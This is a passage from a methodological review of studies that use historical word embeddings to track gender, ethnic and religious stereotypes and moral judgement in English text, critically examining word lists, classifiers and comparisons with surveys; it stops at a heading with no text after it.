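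From 1960 onwards, adjectives for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade. At that rate, they would have been equally close to men and women soon after 2020. Adjectives for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no clear trend over the same period.

The paper claims that portrayals of women changed abruptly between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. The researchers scored several hundred adjectives in each decade and correlated each decade's scores with every other decade's. The pattern of correlations changed more between the 1960s and 1970s than between any other neighbouring pair of decades (p < 0.0001).

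The supplement repeats the test with occupations instead of adjectives, and with embeddings made by singular value decomposition instead of word2vec. The date of the largest break depends on the combination of word type and embedding method.

| Words scored | Embedding method | Largest break |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | word2vec | 1960s to 1970s |
| Occupations | word2vec | 1980s to 1990s |
| Adjectives | Singular value decomposition | 1970s to 1980s |
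| Occupations | Singular value decomposition | 1970s to 1980s |

In all four versions, the largest break comes sometime after the 1960s. This is compatible with an effect of the women's movement, but the results don't support a precise date. The test also cannot separate the movement's effect from the effects of other changes in American life or publishing in those years.

Garg's team took most of its adjectives from general lists of personality words. Bhatia and Bhatia, in *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, used the same historical embeddings and the same score, but took their traits from three sets that psychologists had developed to measure gender stereotypes. One was the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that lists "assertive" and "independent" as stereotypically masculine, and "gentle" and "compassionate" as stereotypically feminine. They registered their plan before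 running the analysis, so they couldn't quietly choose the traits that gave the neatest result.

In all three sets, masculine traits were closer to male words than feminine traits were in every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Over that period, feminine traits such as gentleness moved away from female words and towards male words. Masculine traits such as assertiveness showed no significant trend in any of the sets.

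Bhatia and Bhatia had predicted that both kinds of trait would change as women moved into paid work, because social role theory holds that people form stereotypes by watching what men and women do. One possible reason they give for the different result is that women joined the workforce but remained rare in senior management, where people would see them being dominant or competitive.

Two trends don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant. A direct test of whether the gap between masculine and feminine traits had shrunk gave a convincing result only for the Bem traits. The second set of traits just missed the significance threshold, which was stricter because the researchers ran several tests, and the third showed no significant change. In an unplanned analysis of the longer period 1830–2010, the gap shrank significantly in all three sets.

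Physical traits, such as "burly" for men and "petite" for women, had one of the largest gender gaps, with no sign of a trend over time. The gap for appearance words in Garg's data also stayed flat. People's ideas about who is muscular depend partly on bodies, which changed much less than jobs did.

Bhatia and Bhatia also measured the distances from men and from women separately, and found a different pattern for each set of traits. In one set, the feminine traits moved away from women and stayed about as far from men as before. In another, they moved closer to both, but more to men. In the third, they moved away from both, but more from women. The general use of these words also changes, for example if writers start using "warm" more often for rooms and less often for people. The relative score removes much of this background change. But because the main result is relative, it doesn't show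 that writers began to describe men as gentle.

### Ethnic groups and religion

Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent ethnic groups. They took the surnames most common in or most typical of each group and kept those that appeared most often in the historical text. Surnames could not separate Black from White Americans because the two groups share many of them, such as Williams, Jackson and Robinson. The best-known study of ethnic stereotypes in American text therefore leaves out Black Americans, the group at the centre of most research on American racism.

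In Google News, census data explained a moderate amount of the variation in occupation scores for Hispanic surnames (r² = 0.279), but very little for Asian ones (r² = 0.065). The occupations closest to Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "chemist", which fits the stereotype of Asian Americans as a studious "model minority". Those closest to Hispanic surnames included "housekeeper", "janitor" and "mechanic".

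To check the adjectives, the researchers used three surveys, published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which Princeton students reported the traits they associated with various nationalities. They looked only at the answers about Chinese people. The survey percentages explained 15% of the variation in the scores for Chinese surnames. For 12 adjectives, they could also compare the change in the survey between 1933 and 1969 with the change in the embedding, which gave an r² of 0.472 (p = 0.014). This result is encouraging because historians mostly want to know about change, but with so few words, one unusual adjective could affect it greatly.

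The ten adjectives closest to Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". In 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". Garg and colleagues also tracked a fixed list of words that writers used for outsiders, such as "devious" and "venomous". Its association with Asian surnames fell steadily over the century, except around the Second World War. The fixed list is better evidence than the top-ten lists because its words stay the same throughout.

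The researchers again looked for abrupt changes, and found one between the 1950s and 1960s and another between the 1970s and 1980s. They connect the first with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in immigration from Asia. But the act passed midway through the 1960s, so much of the text in that decade's embedding predates it. The researchers connect the second change with the growing number of American-born Asian Americans.

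As a comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on Hispanic surnames, where they expected no sudden change because no single event dominates the history of Hispanic immigration. They describe the changes as more gradual, but their test found a break between the 1920s and 1930s (p = 0.002). For Russian surnames, it found one between the 1940s and 1950s, when the Cold War began. A reader who knows the history can find a plausible event for most dates, so a break is more convincing if researchers predict the date before running the test.

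The study's other example uses New York Times text from 1988 to 2005. Garg and colleagues measured how close words for Islam and words for Christianity were to about 50 words related to terrorism. The words for Islam were closer throughout the period, and the gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The timing makes sense, but the word lists make the result difficult to interpret. The terrorism list contains "military", "war", "soldier" and "revolution", so reports of any war in a mainly Muslim country would raise the score. The Islam list also includes political titles such as "emir", "sultan" and "ayatollah", while the Christianity list has "baptism", "salvation" and "gospel". News reports of conflict mention rulers more often than baptism. Because the lists did not change, the increase over time is easier to trust than the size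 of the gap between the two religions. Still, the increase could reflect more reporting of attacks as well as a more hostile view of Muslims.

### New words with the same tone

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, avoided the surname problem by using names for the groups themselves, such as "Caucasian" and "European" for White people. This let them include Black Americans. They studied 14 groups defined by race or nationality, gender, age, weight and wealth, in Google Books from 1800 to 1999. They ranked a list of about 600 traits, rather than a few chosen in advance, by how much closer each was to one group, such as poor people, than to a contrasting group, such as rich people.

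On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits were still in the top ten a decade later. The researchers measured the tone of each list by averaging modern ratings of how positive or negative its traits are, on a scale from −4 to 4. Nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in tone over the two centuries. The lists for Asian, Native American, young and fat people became less positive. Only the list for poor people became more positive, though it stayed negative.

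Charlesworth and colleagues treat the content of a stereotype separately from its tone, and found far more change in the content. In 1850, for example, the traits closest to Black people included "rebellious", "helpless" and "cruel". By 1950 they included "envious", "untidy" and "unruly". Tracking a single word would make a stereotype appear to fade, even though another negative word had replaced it.

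But the lack of a significant trend doesn't rule out a slow improvement, because the average of ten traits is bound to fluctuate when most of the ten change each decade. The researchers also used today's ratings, which assumes that people in 1800 found the same words insulting. They cite earlier work in which such ratings stayed fairly stable, but that work covered decades, not two centuries.

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, partly addressed both problems. They studied 58 stigmatised groups, including homeless people, blind people and people with depression, in books from 1900 to 2000. They adjusted the trait ratings to the period and estimated an average trend across all the groups. The tone became more negative by 0.003 per decade, and the whole range of likely values was small enough that they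 counted it as no change. They got a similar result from the Corpus of Historical American English, so a change in the mix of books probably doesn't explain it.

The average tone stayed flat, but the tone changed for 25 groups and stayed about the same for the other 33. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler suggest a mechanism for each pattern. Tone may stay the same through "reproducibility", in which writers keep up the same negativity towards a group, often in new words, so that a group once called "lazy" is later called "helpless" or "ugly". It may change through "replacement", in which negativity moves from one group to another. They cite the period from 1915 to 1930, when hostility in northern American cities shifted from European immigrants to Black Americans arriving from the South.

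The classification doesn't fully support these labels. The researchers counted a group under "replacement" if its tone changed at all, which doesn't show that negativity moved to or from another group. Two groups could improve and two others get worse for four unrelated reasons while the average stayed flat.

Some of the traits look suspicious. In the most recent decade of each study, "suave" is among the top ten traits for Asian, Black and Native American people, and for blind people, homeless people and gangs. "Glum" appears on four of those six lists. The 1990 lists for Asian and Native American people share seven of their ten traits. Writers probably didn't see all these groups as suave. More likely, uncommon words have unreliable vectors that happen to lie close to the vectors of other uncommon words, including the names of many minority groups. If so, part of the steady negativity comes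 from the embedding, regardless of what writers thought.

Some of the traits listed for people with illnesses seem to describe the illness rather than the person. In 2000, the list for people who have had a heart attack includes "severe", "persistent" and "patient" (probably the noun rather than the trait).

### Where the choice of words changes the answer

The best-supported result is that gender associations weakened. Three teams found this with different word lists, and it appears in both Google Books and the smaller balanced corpus. A fourth team, Charlesworth and colleagues, instead correlated the similarities of about 400 traits to men with their similarities to women. The correlation rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in 1990, meaning that the two groups came to share most of their associations. The four findings are not all independent, though, because Bhatia and Bhatia reused Garg's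 embeddings, and the other two teams both used the HistWords vectors for Google Books.

The teams disagree more about particular areas. Jones and colleagues found science closer to men and the arts closer to women. Bhatia and Bhatia ran a similar test comparing science with the humanities and found neither a gender gap nor a trend. They used text about American life in the twentieth century, while Jones's team used two centuries of books from university libraries, where scientific works are probably overrepresented. Both teams found a shrinking gender gap on career and family, but Bhatia and Bhatia attribute the change to the career words alone.

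The results for competence are also mixed. The 28 adjectives on Garg's list became more closely associated with women after 1960. Bhatia and Bhatia used a different list of competence words over the whole period from the 1910s and found them more closely associated with men, with no trend. An accurate headline could therefore report either progress or stagnation, depending on the list used.

The results for Asian people differ between surnames and group names. Hostile words became less closely associated with Asian surnames between 1910 and 1990, while the top traits for the group names became less positive between 1800 and 1999. For 1990, the top ten traits for surnames and the top ten for group names have none in common. Part of the reason may be that a surname usually refers to a particular person, such as a scientist or a character in a novel, while a group name appears in general statements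 about a people. The periods and collections of text also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the names.

The choice of groups also affects how stable stereotypes appear. Charlesworth and colleagues compared each group's full list of trait associations across all pairs of decades. The average correlation was 0.87 for women and 0.85 for men, but 0.59 for Asian people and 0.54 for Hispanic people. The racial and national groups all had lower averages than the other groups. The researchers take this as evidence that racial categories are more arbitrary than gender or age, and therefore more open to change. But words for men and women are among the most common in the language, while words for Hispanic people were rare in English books for much of the period. Rare words give noisier vectors, which would lower the correlations even if attitudes had stayed the same.

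All five studies use English text. Jones and colleagues leave open whether the decline in gender associations would also appear in other languages.

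## Can the same method track changes in moral judgement?

Garg's team scored occupations by how close they were to words for men and words for women. The same arithmetic gives any noun a moral score in any decade if the gendered words are replaced with moral seed words, such as "compassion" and "brutality". A researcher could use it to look for the decade in which English writers came to see slavery as wrong. As with personality traits, there is no census data to check the answer against. The seed words are also chosen by modern researchers, and some of them meant something else in 1800.

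### Moral Foundations Theory and its dictionary

Most of these studies take their seed words from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to classify the quick, intuitive reactions that people across cultures have to right and wrong. Each of its five foundations pairs a virtue with a vice, giving ten categories.

| Virtue | Vice | What it concerns |
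|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Suffering, kindness and cruelty |
| Fairness | Cheating | Equal treatment, rights and returning favours |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Duties to one's own group |
| Authority | Subversion | Obedience, rank and tradition |
| Sanctity | Degradation | Purity of body and spirit, self-control |

Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published a dictionary of words for each moral foundation in 2009. According to *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019), six researchers listed synonyms, antonyms and associations for each foundation. They then deleted words whose main meaning isn't moral, such as "just", and four raters checked some of the remaining words in context.

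Wheeler and colleagues simply counted how often the dictionary's words appear in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. Words about authority became more common after about 1950, peaked in the late 1960s and then fell steeply. This pattern was sharpest for vice words such as "dissent" and "rebel", so the peak probably reflects writing about challenges to authority rather than growing respect for it. The fairness words showed no single trend. When the researchers split them at random into two halves, the halves moved in opposite directions over the century (a correlation of −0.82).

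The choice of dictionary also affects the results. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three published versions. The first two share only 281 words, less than half of the first version, and about 90% of the words in the third appear in neither of the others. The second lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a study that used it to examine attitudes to parents would partly measure the compilers' own assumptions.

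### Classifying a word in three steps

Counting moral words doesn't show what writers thought of any particular thing. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, tried to find this out from the HistWords embeddings, which come already aligned across decades. They classify each word in three steps:

1. **Is it morally relevant?** They compare the word with the dictionary's moral words and with an equal number of neutral words. The neutral words come from a list of about 14,000 that people had rated for pleasantness, and are the ones rated closest to the middle.
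2. **Is it good or bad?** They compare it with all the virtue words and all the vice words.
3. **Which foundation does it touch?** They compare it with each of the ten categories.

At each step they average the vectors of the seed words in each class, which gives a point called a centroid, and measure the straight-line distance from the word to every centroid. They turn the distances into probabilities:

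p(c | q) = exp(−‖q − m_c‖) / sum over all classes k of exp(−‖q − m_k‖)

Here q is the word's vector and m_c is the centroid of class c. Suppose "slavery" is 1.1 from the virtue centroid and 0.9 from the vice centroid. The probability of vice is then e^−0.9 / (e^−0.9 + e^−1.1), or 0.55. With only two classes, the formula reduces to

log [ p(vice) / p(virtue) ] = ‖q − m_virtue‖ − ‖q − m_vice‖

which is 0.2 in this example. Apart from the scaling of the vectors, this is Garg's relative norm distance for a single word, with virtue and vice in place of men and women.

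To test the classifier, Xie and colleagues removed one seed word at a time, recalculated the centroids and checked whether the classifier assigned the removed word to the correct class.

| Step | Guessing | Google Books, 1990s | COHA, 1990s | Google Books, average of all decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Virtue or vice | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
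| Which of ten categories | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Three more complicated classifiers did about as well, so they kept this one, which has no settings to tune.

In the Google Books embeddings, "slavery" is on the border between virtue and vice at the start of the nineteenth century. It moves towards the centre of vice over the next 200 years, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moves the other way and ends up under fairness. The paper attributes this to writers in the age of monarchy seeing democracy as subversive. But its table of changing words lists the earliest category for "democracy" as authority, on the virtue side.

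### Does the score measure moral judgement?

The accuracy figures show that the dictionary's categories occupy different regions of the embedding. The method needs this separation to work, but the separation doesn't show that the classifier is right about "slavery" in 1820. The test may also be rather easy, because about half of the dictionary's entries are word stems. If the seed list contains several forms of one stem, removing "disobeyed" still leaves "disobey" in the centroid.

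Xie and colleagues compared their method with human judgement by correlating the probability that a word is good with the pleasantness ratings. The correlation was 0.43 for Google Books and 0.38 for COHA, so pleasantness explains less than a fifth of the variation. They didn't expect a perfect match, since "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. The figure is hard to interpret, because a correlation near zero would suggest that the score doesn't measure good and bad at all, while one near 1 would suggest that it measures only pleasantness. A more useful test would use words whose pleasantness and moral value differ, such as those for unpleasant duties and enjoyable vices.

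Pleasantness also affects the first step, because the neutral words are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The classifier therefore learns to separate moral words from bland ones, and could count a word like "earthquake" as morally relevant because it is upsetting.

The only comparison with a survey of moral opinion uses the Pew Research Center's 2013 Global Attitudes survey. People in 40 countries said whether each of eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality, was acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. Xie and colleagues compared the answers with scores from the 1990s embedding and reported "a visible correspondence". But with only eight topics, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and English books are an odd source to compare with respondents in 40 countries. Most importantly, the comparison covers one date, so it can't show whether the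 scores follow changes in opinion.

A change in a word's meaning can also look like a change in moral judgement. "Gay" became morally relevant in the embeddings during the twentieth century because it had come to mean "homosexual". We can learn little from its curve about what Victorians thought of homosexuality, because they used other words for it.

### Why so many words start under authority

Xie and colleagues also searched for words whose moral standing had changed. They took the 10,000 most common nouns, fitted a straight line to each one's scores over 20 decades, and listed the ten that had moved most towards good and the ten most towards bad. They acknowledge having no independent record to check these lists against.

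Thirteen of the twenty nouns, including "humiliation", "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion", start under authority, on the virtue side. The table gives 1800 as the "switching period", apparently the first decade in which a noun counted as morally relevant, for twelve of these thirteen and none of the other seven. The classifier therefore assigned all the nouns in the table that counted as morally relevant in its earliest decade to authority.

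Some of this is because the nouns aren't a random sample. A noun can only fall far towards bad if it starts out fairly good, so the sample favours the five virtue categories. Even so, eight of the ten falling nouns start in the authority category, while an even spread across the five would put two there. A few of the labels are defensible. Writers around 1800 used "humiliation" for humbling oneself before God, which is close to obedience. The authority label is harder to defend for "exertion", which later moves to degradation.

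Authority may be a default category, which collects words that don't fit anywhere else. The geometry allows for this, because

‖q − m‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖m‖² − 2 q · m

If a noun has little to do with any of the categories, q · m is close to zero for all of them, and the nearest centroid is the shortest one. As with Garg's group averages, a centroid is shorter when its seed words are more scattered. For a noun of length 1, an unrelated centroid is 1.08 away if its length is 0.4 and 1.22 away if its length is 0.7. So if the authority words were the most scattered list in the embedding for 1800, the method could assign "cheerfulness" to authority without any link to obedience.

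The published tables fit this explanation but can't confirm it. A simple check would be to run the classifier on a few hundred random nouns from 1800 and count how many it assigns to authority. Until someone does this, the classifier's first two steps deserve more trust than the third. The third step also puts modern "abortion" under cheating and "foreigner" under authority. It moves "behavior" from harm, a vice, to authority, a virtue, even though the word is on the list of nouns that became worse.

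### When the moral words change meaning

*Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) studied how the meanings of the seed words themselves changed. In the early nineteenth century, "discrimination" mostly meant telling things apart, and it only later came to mean unjust treatment. The neighbours of "worth" in the 1900s were currencies, such as rubles and livres, but by the 1950s they included "treasure" and "dignity". Between the 1800s and the 1990s, 396 words in the second version of the dictionary became clearly more moral in meaning, while 290 stayed stable.

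This can create a false trend in a word whose own use never changed. Suppose "slavery" is always 1.0 from the neutral centroid. In 1800 it is 1.1 from the moral centroid, because many of the moral seed words still refer to sorting and prices. By 1990 those words have become moral terms, and the distance is 0.8. The probability that "slavery" is morally relevant rises from 0.48 to 0.55, so the classifier now labels it morally relevant.

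Researchers can instead calculate the centroids once, from the 1990s embedding, and compare every earlier decade with them. Ramezani and colleagues do this and describe it as Xie's method, though Xie's paper refers to "word embeddings for each decade". Fixed centroids stop the seed words from moving, but they measure how close the past was to modern morality. If writers in 1800 condemned something in terms that have since lost their moral force, it would look morally neutral. Fixed centroids also depend on accurately aligning embeddings from decades nearly 200 years apart.

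The count of 396 words has its own circularity. The dictionary words make up the 1990s moral centroid, so each word's modern vector helps set the centroid against which its older vectors are measured. Any drift in meaning or error in the alignment will tend to put those older vectors further away. But Ramezani and colleagues have other evidence that much of the change is real. They repeated the analysis on moral words from the *Historical Thesaurus of English*, leaving out those in the dictionary, and again found more words that had changed (442) than stayed stable (302). The neighbours of the changing words also became more abstract around the date of the change, by more than at random dates.

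Their best check uses metaphors recorded by lexicographers rather than embeddings. Of the 273 metaphors that link morality with another area of meaning, in either direction, 242 involve a word from elsewhere taking on a moral sense. This confirms that moral vocabulary often comes from other areas of meaning, but it doesn't show whether people's moral views changed.

Researchers can limit the damage by measuring the drift in meaning and adjusting for it. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler did this for some of the stigmatised groups they studied, controlling for how far each group's names had changed meaning, how many other meanings they had and how common they were. The average negativity still showed no trend. Nobody seems to have made the same adjustments to the curves for "slavery" and "democracy".

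### Tracing a change to its source

A curve is easier to believe if a researcher can find the text responsible for it. In earlier work, *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Aida Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) followed public figures and countries through news articles. For each article, they kept only the sentences that mention the person or country, removed the words that Xie's classifier labelled morally irrelevant, and averaged the vectors of the remaining words. They scored this average with Xie's centroids, then averaged the scores for each month.

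When a score changed abruptly, they used a topic model, a program that groups articles by the words they share, to divide the coverage into ten topics. They then calculated, for each topic o,

ΔS(o) = | score after the change, leaving out topic o − score before the change |

The researchers treat the topic with the smallest ΔS as the source of the change, because removing it best restores the old score. In the *New York Times*, Bill Clinton's score fell between December 1997 and March 1998. The source topic included "lawyer", "Starr" and "Lewinsky", from the scandal over his affair with Monica Lewinsky. The method also found sensible topics for the Gulf War, the attacks of September 11, the SARS outbreak and the invasion of Iraq. The researchers chose these events because they were famous, so this tests whether the method finds explanations that are already well known.

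They make "minimal claims about the causes of moral change", and some of their results show why. In coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic, the score of Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, fell in late spring 2020, and the source topic included "George Floyd", "injustice" and "racism". Cuomo may just have appeared in sentences about a police killing and the protests that followed, without reporters thinking any worse of him. For China, the authority score rose in early 2020 with a topic that included "flu", "cough" and "ventilator", which is another hint that miscellaneous words end up under authority.

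The 2021 study does have a better check against human judgement than Xie's. The researchers compared their scores for 53 people, groups and ideas, across six topics, with labels that people had given to about 21,000 tweets. The correlation was 0.81 for good against bad, but 0.31 for moral relevance, 0.29 for authority and 0.06 for harm. Here too, the method is much better at telling praise from blame than at identifying the kind of moral concern. Nguyen and colleagues got an even worse result when they scored each text by comparing its average word vector with the average vector of the seed words. Texts that touched on a given foundation scored higher than texts that didn't in only 51% to 59% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. A language model that they trained on labelled examples was right 83% to 85% of the time.

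### Later studies and their outside checks

Newer methods use whole sentences, which avoids some of the trouble with single words, but they don't always come with better evidence about the past. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) retrained a sentence encoder, a program that turns a sentence into one vector, on books and news from different periods between 1510 and 2009, then compared questions such as "Should I kill people?" with the answers yes and no. Its main checks are a WEAT-style word score (a correlation of 0.73) and a modern list of positive and negative words. The encoder had already learned from modern web text, so present-day values could affect the results for the sixteenth century. Even the original modern version rated "torture prisoners" as something one should do.

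*Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks its measurements against the political positions of officials in eleventh-century China. The statesman Wang Anshi introduced reforms that divided the country's officials, and a modern scholar has recorded where 137 of them stood. The researchers took questionnaires on traditionalism and respect for authority, replaced each item with a similar quotation in classical Chinese, and measured how close each official's surviving writings were to the quotations. Officials whose writings were closer to the authority quotations supported the reforms less (a correlation of −0.47 among 56 officials). With a simpler scale of for, neutral or against, the correlation was −0.31 among 108 officials.

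The officials' positions are much closer to what a historian needs than modern ratings of pleasantness, because they are facts about the officials rather than their vocabulary. But the reforms were government policy, so respect for authority wouldn't obviously lead an official to oppose them. Traditionalism gave almost the same correlations as respect for authority (−0.44 and −0.28), so the two scores may measure the same thing. The study also compares people who lived at the same time, so it doesn't show that the method can track change over decades.

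The closest thing to an outside check on change over time comes from a study of recent news. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) averaged the dictionary's words for degradation into a single vector for moral disgust. They used it, along with other measures, to study how the *New York Times* wrote about gay people from 1986 to 2015. The descriptions became more humanising overall. Polls moved in the same direction. The share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal rose from 32% in 1986 to 73% in 2019.

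But the result depended on the label. "Homosexual" had much more dehumanising associations than "gay", although both words refer to the same people. By 2013 the newspaper allowed "homosexual" only in quotations, paraphrases and references to sexual activity or clinical orientation. A score based on that word alone would partly reflect the newspaper's style guide.

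## Do the scores agree with what people say in surveys?

Few historical scores can be checked against a poll, as those in the *New York Times* study of gay people were. Researchers have more often tested the method by comparing scores from modern text with the answers of living people. The scores and answers agree well on some subjects and poorly on others. There is much less evidence on whether the scores change when opinions change, and some of it is discouraging.

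### Fifty-seven kinds of people

The broadest test is in Joseph and Morgan's *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (2020). They chose 57 words for kinds of people, which they call identities, such as "nurse", "thug", "senator" and "toddler". Each of 247 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated four identities on seventeen scales. Three of these were good or bad, powerful or powerless, and active or passive. Others covered age, gender and how strongly the word brought to mind each of seven institutions, such as medicine or the family. Respondents also estimated what percentage of people with each identity belong to each of five racial and ethnic groups. On average they thought 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs are Black, the two highest figures for any identity.

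Joseph and Morgan calculated matching scores from twelve public embeddings, using several seed-word lists and formulas, including relative norm distance and projection onto a semantic axis. They also used three older surveys, one of which covered 654 identities. Across combinations, the average correlation between the scores and the survey averages was 0.32, so a typical set of scores accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the survey averages.

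This average includes results from some bad technical choices. When the researchers took the gender seed words from the survey question itself, the correlation was about 0.5 lower than with "he" and "she". The other technical choices mattered less than the subject. The formula made little difference. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, but no embedding was best overall, and nine of the twelve came first on at least one dimension.

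The differences between dimensions were larger. The scores matched the survey best on links with institutions, and they did better on good or bad than on active or passive. They matched well on gender, but poorly on age and race. Garg and colleagues' own checks show a similar gap between gender and ethnicity. (Joseph and Morgan quote those results as correlations of 0.65 and 0.15, but the figures are r² values, so the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.39.)

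A second test looked at single beliefs, such as how old a boy is relative to other identities. The researchers listed the identities that respondents clearly considered younger or older than a boy, then counted how many the embedding put on the same side as the respondents did. Guessing would get half right. The embeddings got 74.9% right on average, and between 71.4% and 82.1% in the three older surveys. But the researchers used whichever embedding, seed words and formula had matched the survey best on each dimension. A historian without a survey from 1910 can't choose a method that way, and should expect a lower figure.

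### Why agreement depends on the spread of the answers

People notice race as readily as gender, yet the scores capture one much better than the other. The difference is mostly statistical. The scores matched the survey better on dimensions where the average answers for the identities were further apart, with a correlation of 0.91 between this spread and the quality of the match.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that each score equals the true average belief plus a random error. Then

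correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the beliefs across the identities and e is the standard deviation of the error. If e is 1 and s is 2, the correlation is 0.89. If e is still 1 but s is only 0.5, the correlation is 0.45. The embedding is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the error is large compared with the differences it has to detect.

Errors in the survey have the same effect. About 15 people rated each identity. If individual answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 15 answers will typically be off by about 5. Even a perfect embedding would then have a correlation with the survey averages of only about 0.70 on a dimension where the true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.98 where their standard deviation is 25.

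The weak result for race therefore depends partly on which identities were on the list. Joseph and Morgan point out that the scores might agree with surveys better for race than for gender if a researcher chose identities with strong racial associations and weak gender ones. In one of their examples, engineers had altered an embedding to remove gender bias. Its gender scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's beliefs about a list of occupations, but 0.4 with their beliefs about the 57 identities.

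The scores were also most accurate for identities at the ends of a scale, which they ranked almost perfectly. The embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly on the dimension for Black people, but not "liberal", and the researchers don't know why. They conclude that embeddings capture our "most extreme and agree-upon beliefs" but are unreliable for more neutral or contested ones.

Their ranking test makes this pattern likely even if every vector is equally accurate. If five identities score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the one at 0 is on average 62.5 points from the others, while the one at 50 is only 37.5 points away, so the middle one is easier to misplace. The evidence about contested beliefs is also indirect. Disagreement among respondents did not consistently predict accuracy, and only distance from the middle did so in all four surveys. The researchers reason that an average can be close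 to the end of a scale only if nearly everyone answers close to that end.

It is still sensible to trust extreme scores more than middle ones. A middle score is hard to interpret because an average of 50 could mean that everyone answered 50, or that half answered 0 and half answered 100. An embedding trained on the writing of two opposed camps has the same problem, because it gives each word a single vector. On a question that divided a society, such as slavery in the 1850s, the score could describe a position that few people held.

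### A survey about steak, and one from 1958

In the published version of *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to place 59 things, such as foods, sports, vehicles and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. One question was how working class or upper class a steak is. Other scales ran from feminine to masculine and from white to African American. The table shows the correlations between the average answers and the things' positions on the matching semantic axes.

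| Text used for the embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

These correlations are much higher than Joseph and Morgan's average, partly because Kozlowski's team chose things they expected to differ widely on the three scales. Gender again has the highest correlation. The correlation for race ranges from 0.27 to 0.75 depending on the embedding, so it is possible to measure race, but the choice of text can matter a great deal.

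Scores from Google Books, the source of most of the long historical series, agree least with surveys on gender, class and race. The researchers suggest that its technical and scientific books contain fewer racial associations than news does. Converting the text to lower case also left them with five pairs of seed words for race instead of seven, and "black" and "white" often refer to colours. They decided not to use these embeddings to study race over time. Charlesworth and colleagues did use Google Books to study racial groups, but with different seed words, so the low figure doesn't apply directly to their results.

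Kozlowski and colleagues also tested an embedding of older text. In 1958, psychologists published the ratings that 30 college students had given to 360 common words on 20 scales, such as kind to cruel. The researchers compared the ratings of 349 of these words with an embedding of books from the 1950s. All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six were above 0.60, including those for good to bad and beautiful to ugly. The low correlations were mostly on scales such as rounded to angular, where the students had put most words near the middle. Joseph and Morgan's rule about spread therefore seems to hold for older text too. Thirty students are a small sample of Americans in 1958, but the match with their ratings shows that the method can work on text from the 1950s.

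### Implicit and explicit attitudes

The surveys so far asked people to describe things. Psychologists also study whether people like things, either by asking them directly (explicit attitudes) or by using the Implicit Association Test. In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) compared embeddings with both kinds of measure. They used about 200,000 responses to 95 versions of the test, each pairing two things, such as dogs and cats, or astrology and science.

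The standard WEAT score explained 13% of the variation in the average test results (r² = 0.13). A second method explained 26%. It learned to predict people's pleasantness ratings for a large set of words from the word vectors, then applied the same formula to the words being compared, such as "dogs" and "cats". It worked much better for tests that showed participants words (r² = 0.55) than for those that showed pictures (r² = 0.12). It wrongly predicted, for example, that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" is also the name of a drug and a fuel.

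The participants had also answered eleven kinds of direct question about each pair. The second method predicted these answers less well, and only three of the eleven relationships were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest relationship was with participants' view of how their culture regards the two things, rather than with their own liking, and its r² was only 0.13.

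*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) found a similar pattern with 55 topics and about 100,000 Americans. Associations in modern English text were strongly related to implicit attitudes but not to explicit ones. This may be because both the text and the reaction times reflect associations that circulate in a culture, whether or not a person endorses them. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of older people, who say they prefer their own age group but favor the young on implicit tests. Durrheim and colleagues therefore describe embeddings as measures of the "bias environment" in which people think and act.

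If that is right, it is misleading to say that a score shows what people believed. But Joseph and Morgan's respondents also answered direct questions, and on several dimensions their answers matched the scores well. The results may differ because Joseph and Morgan's respondents described what nurses or thugs are like, while most of the direct questions in Bhatia and Walasek's data were about respondents' own feelings. Text seems to be a better guide to how a society commonly describes something than to how its members feel about it.

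### The right order with the wrong trend

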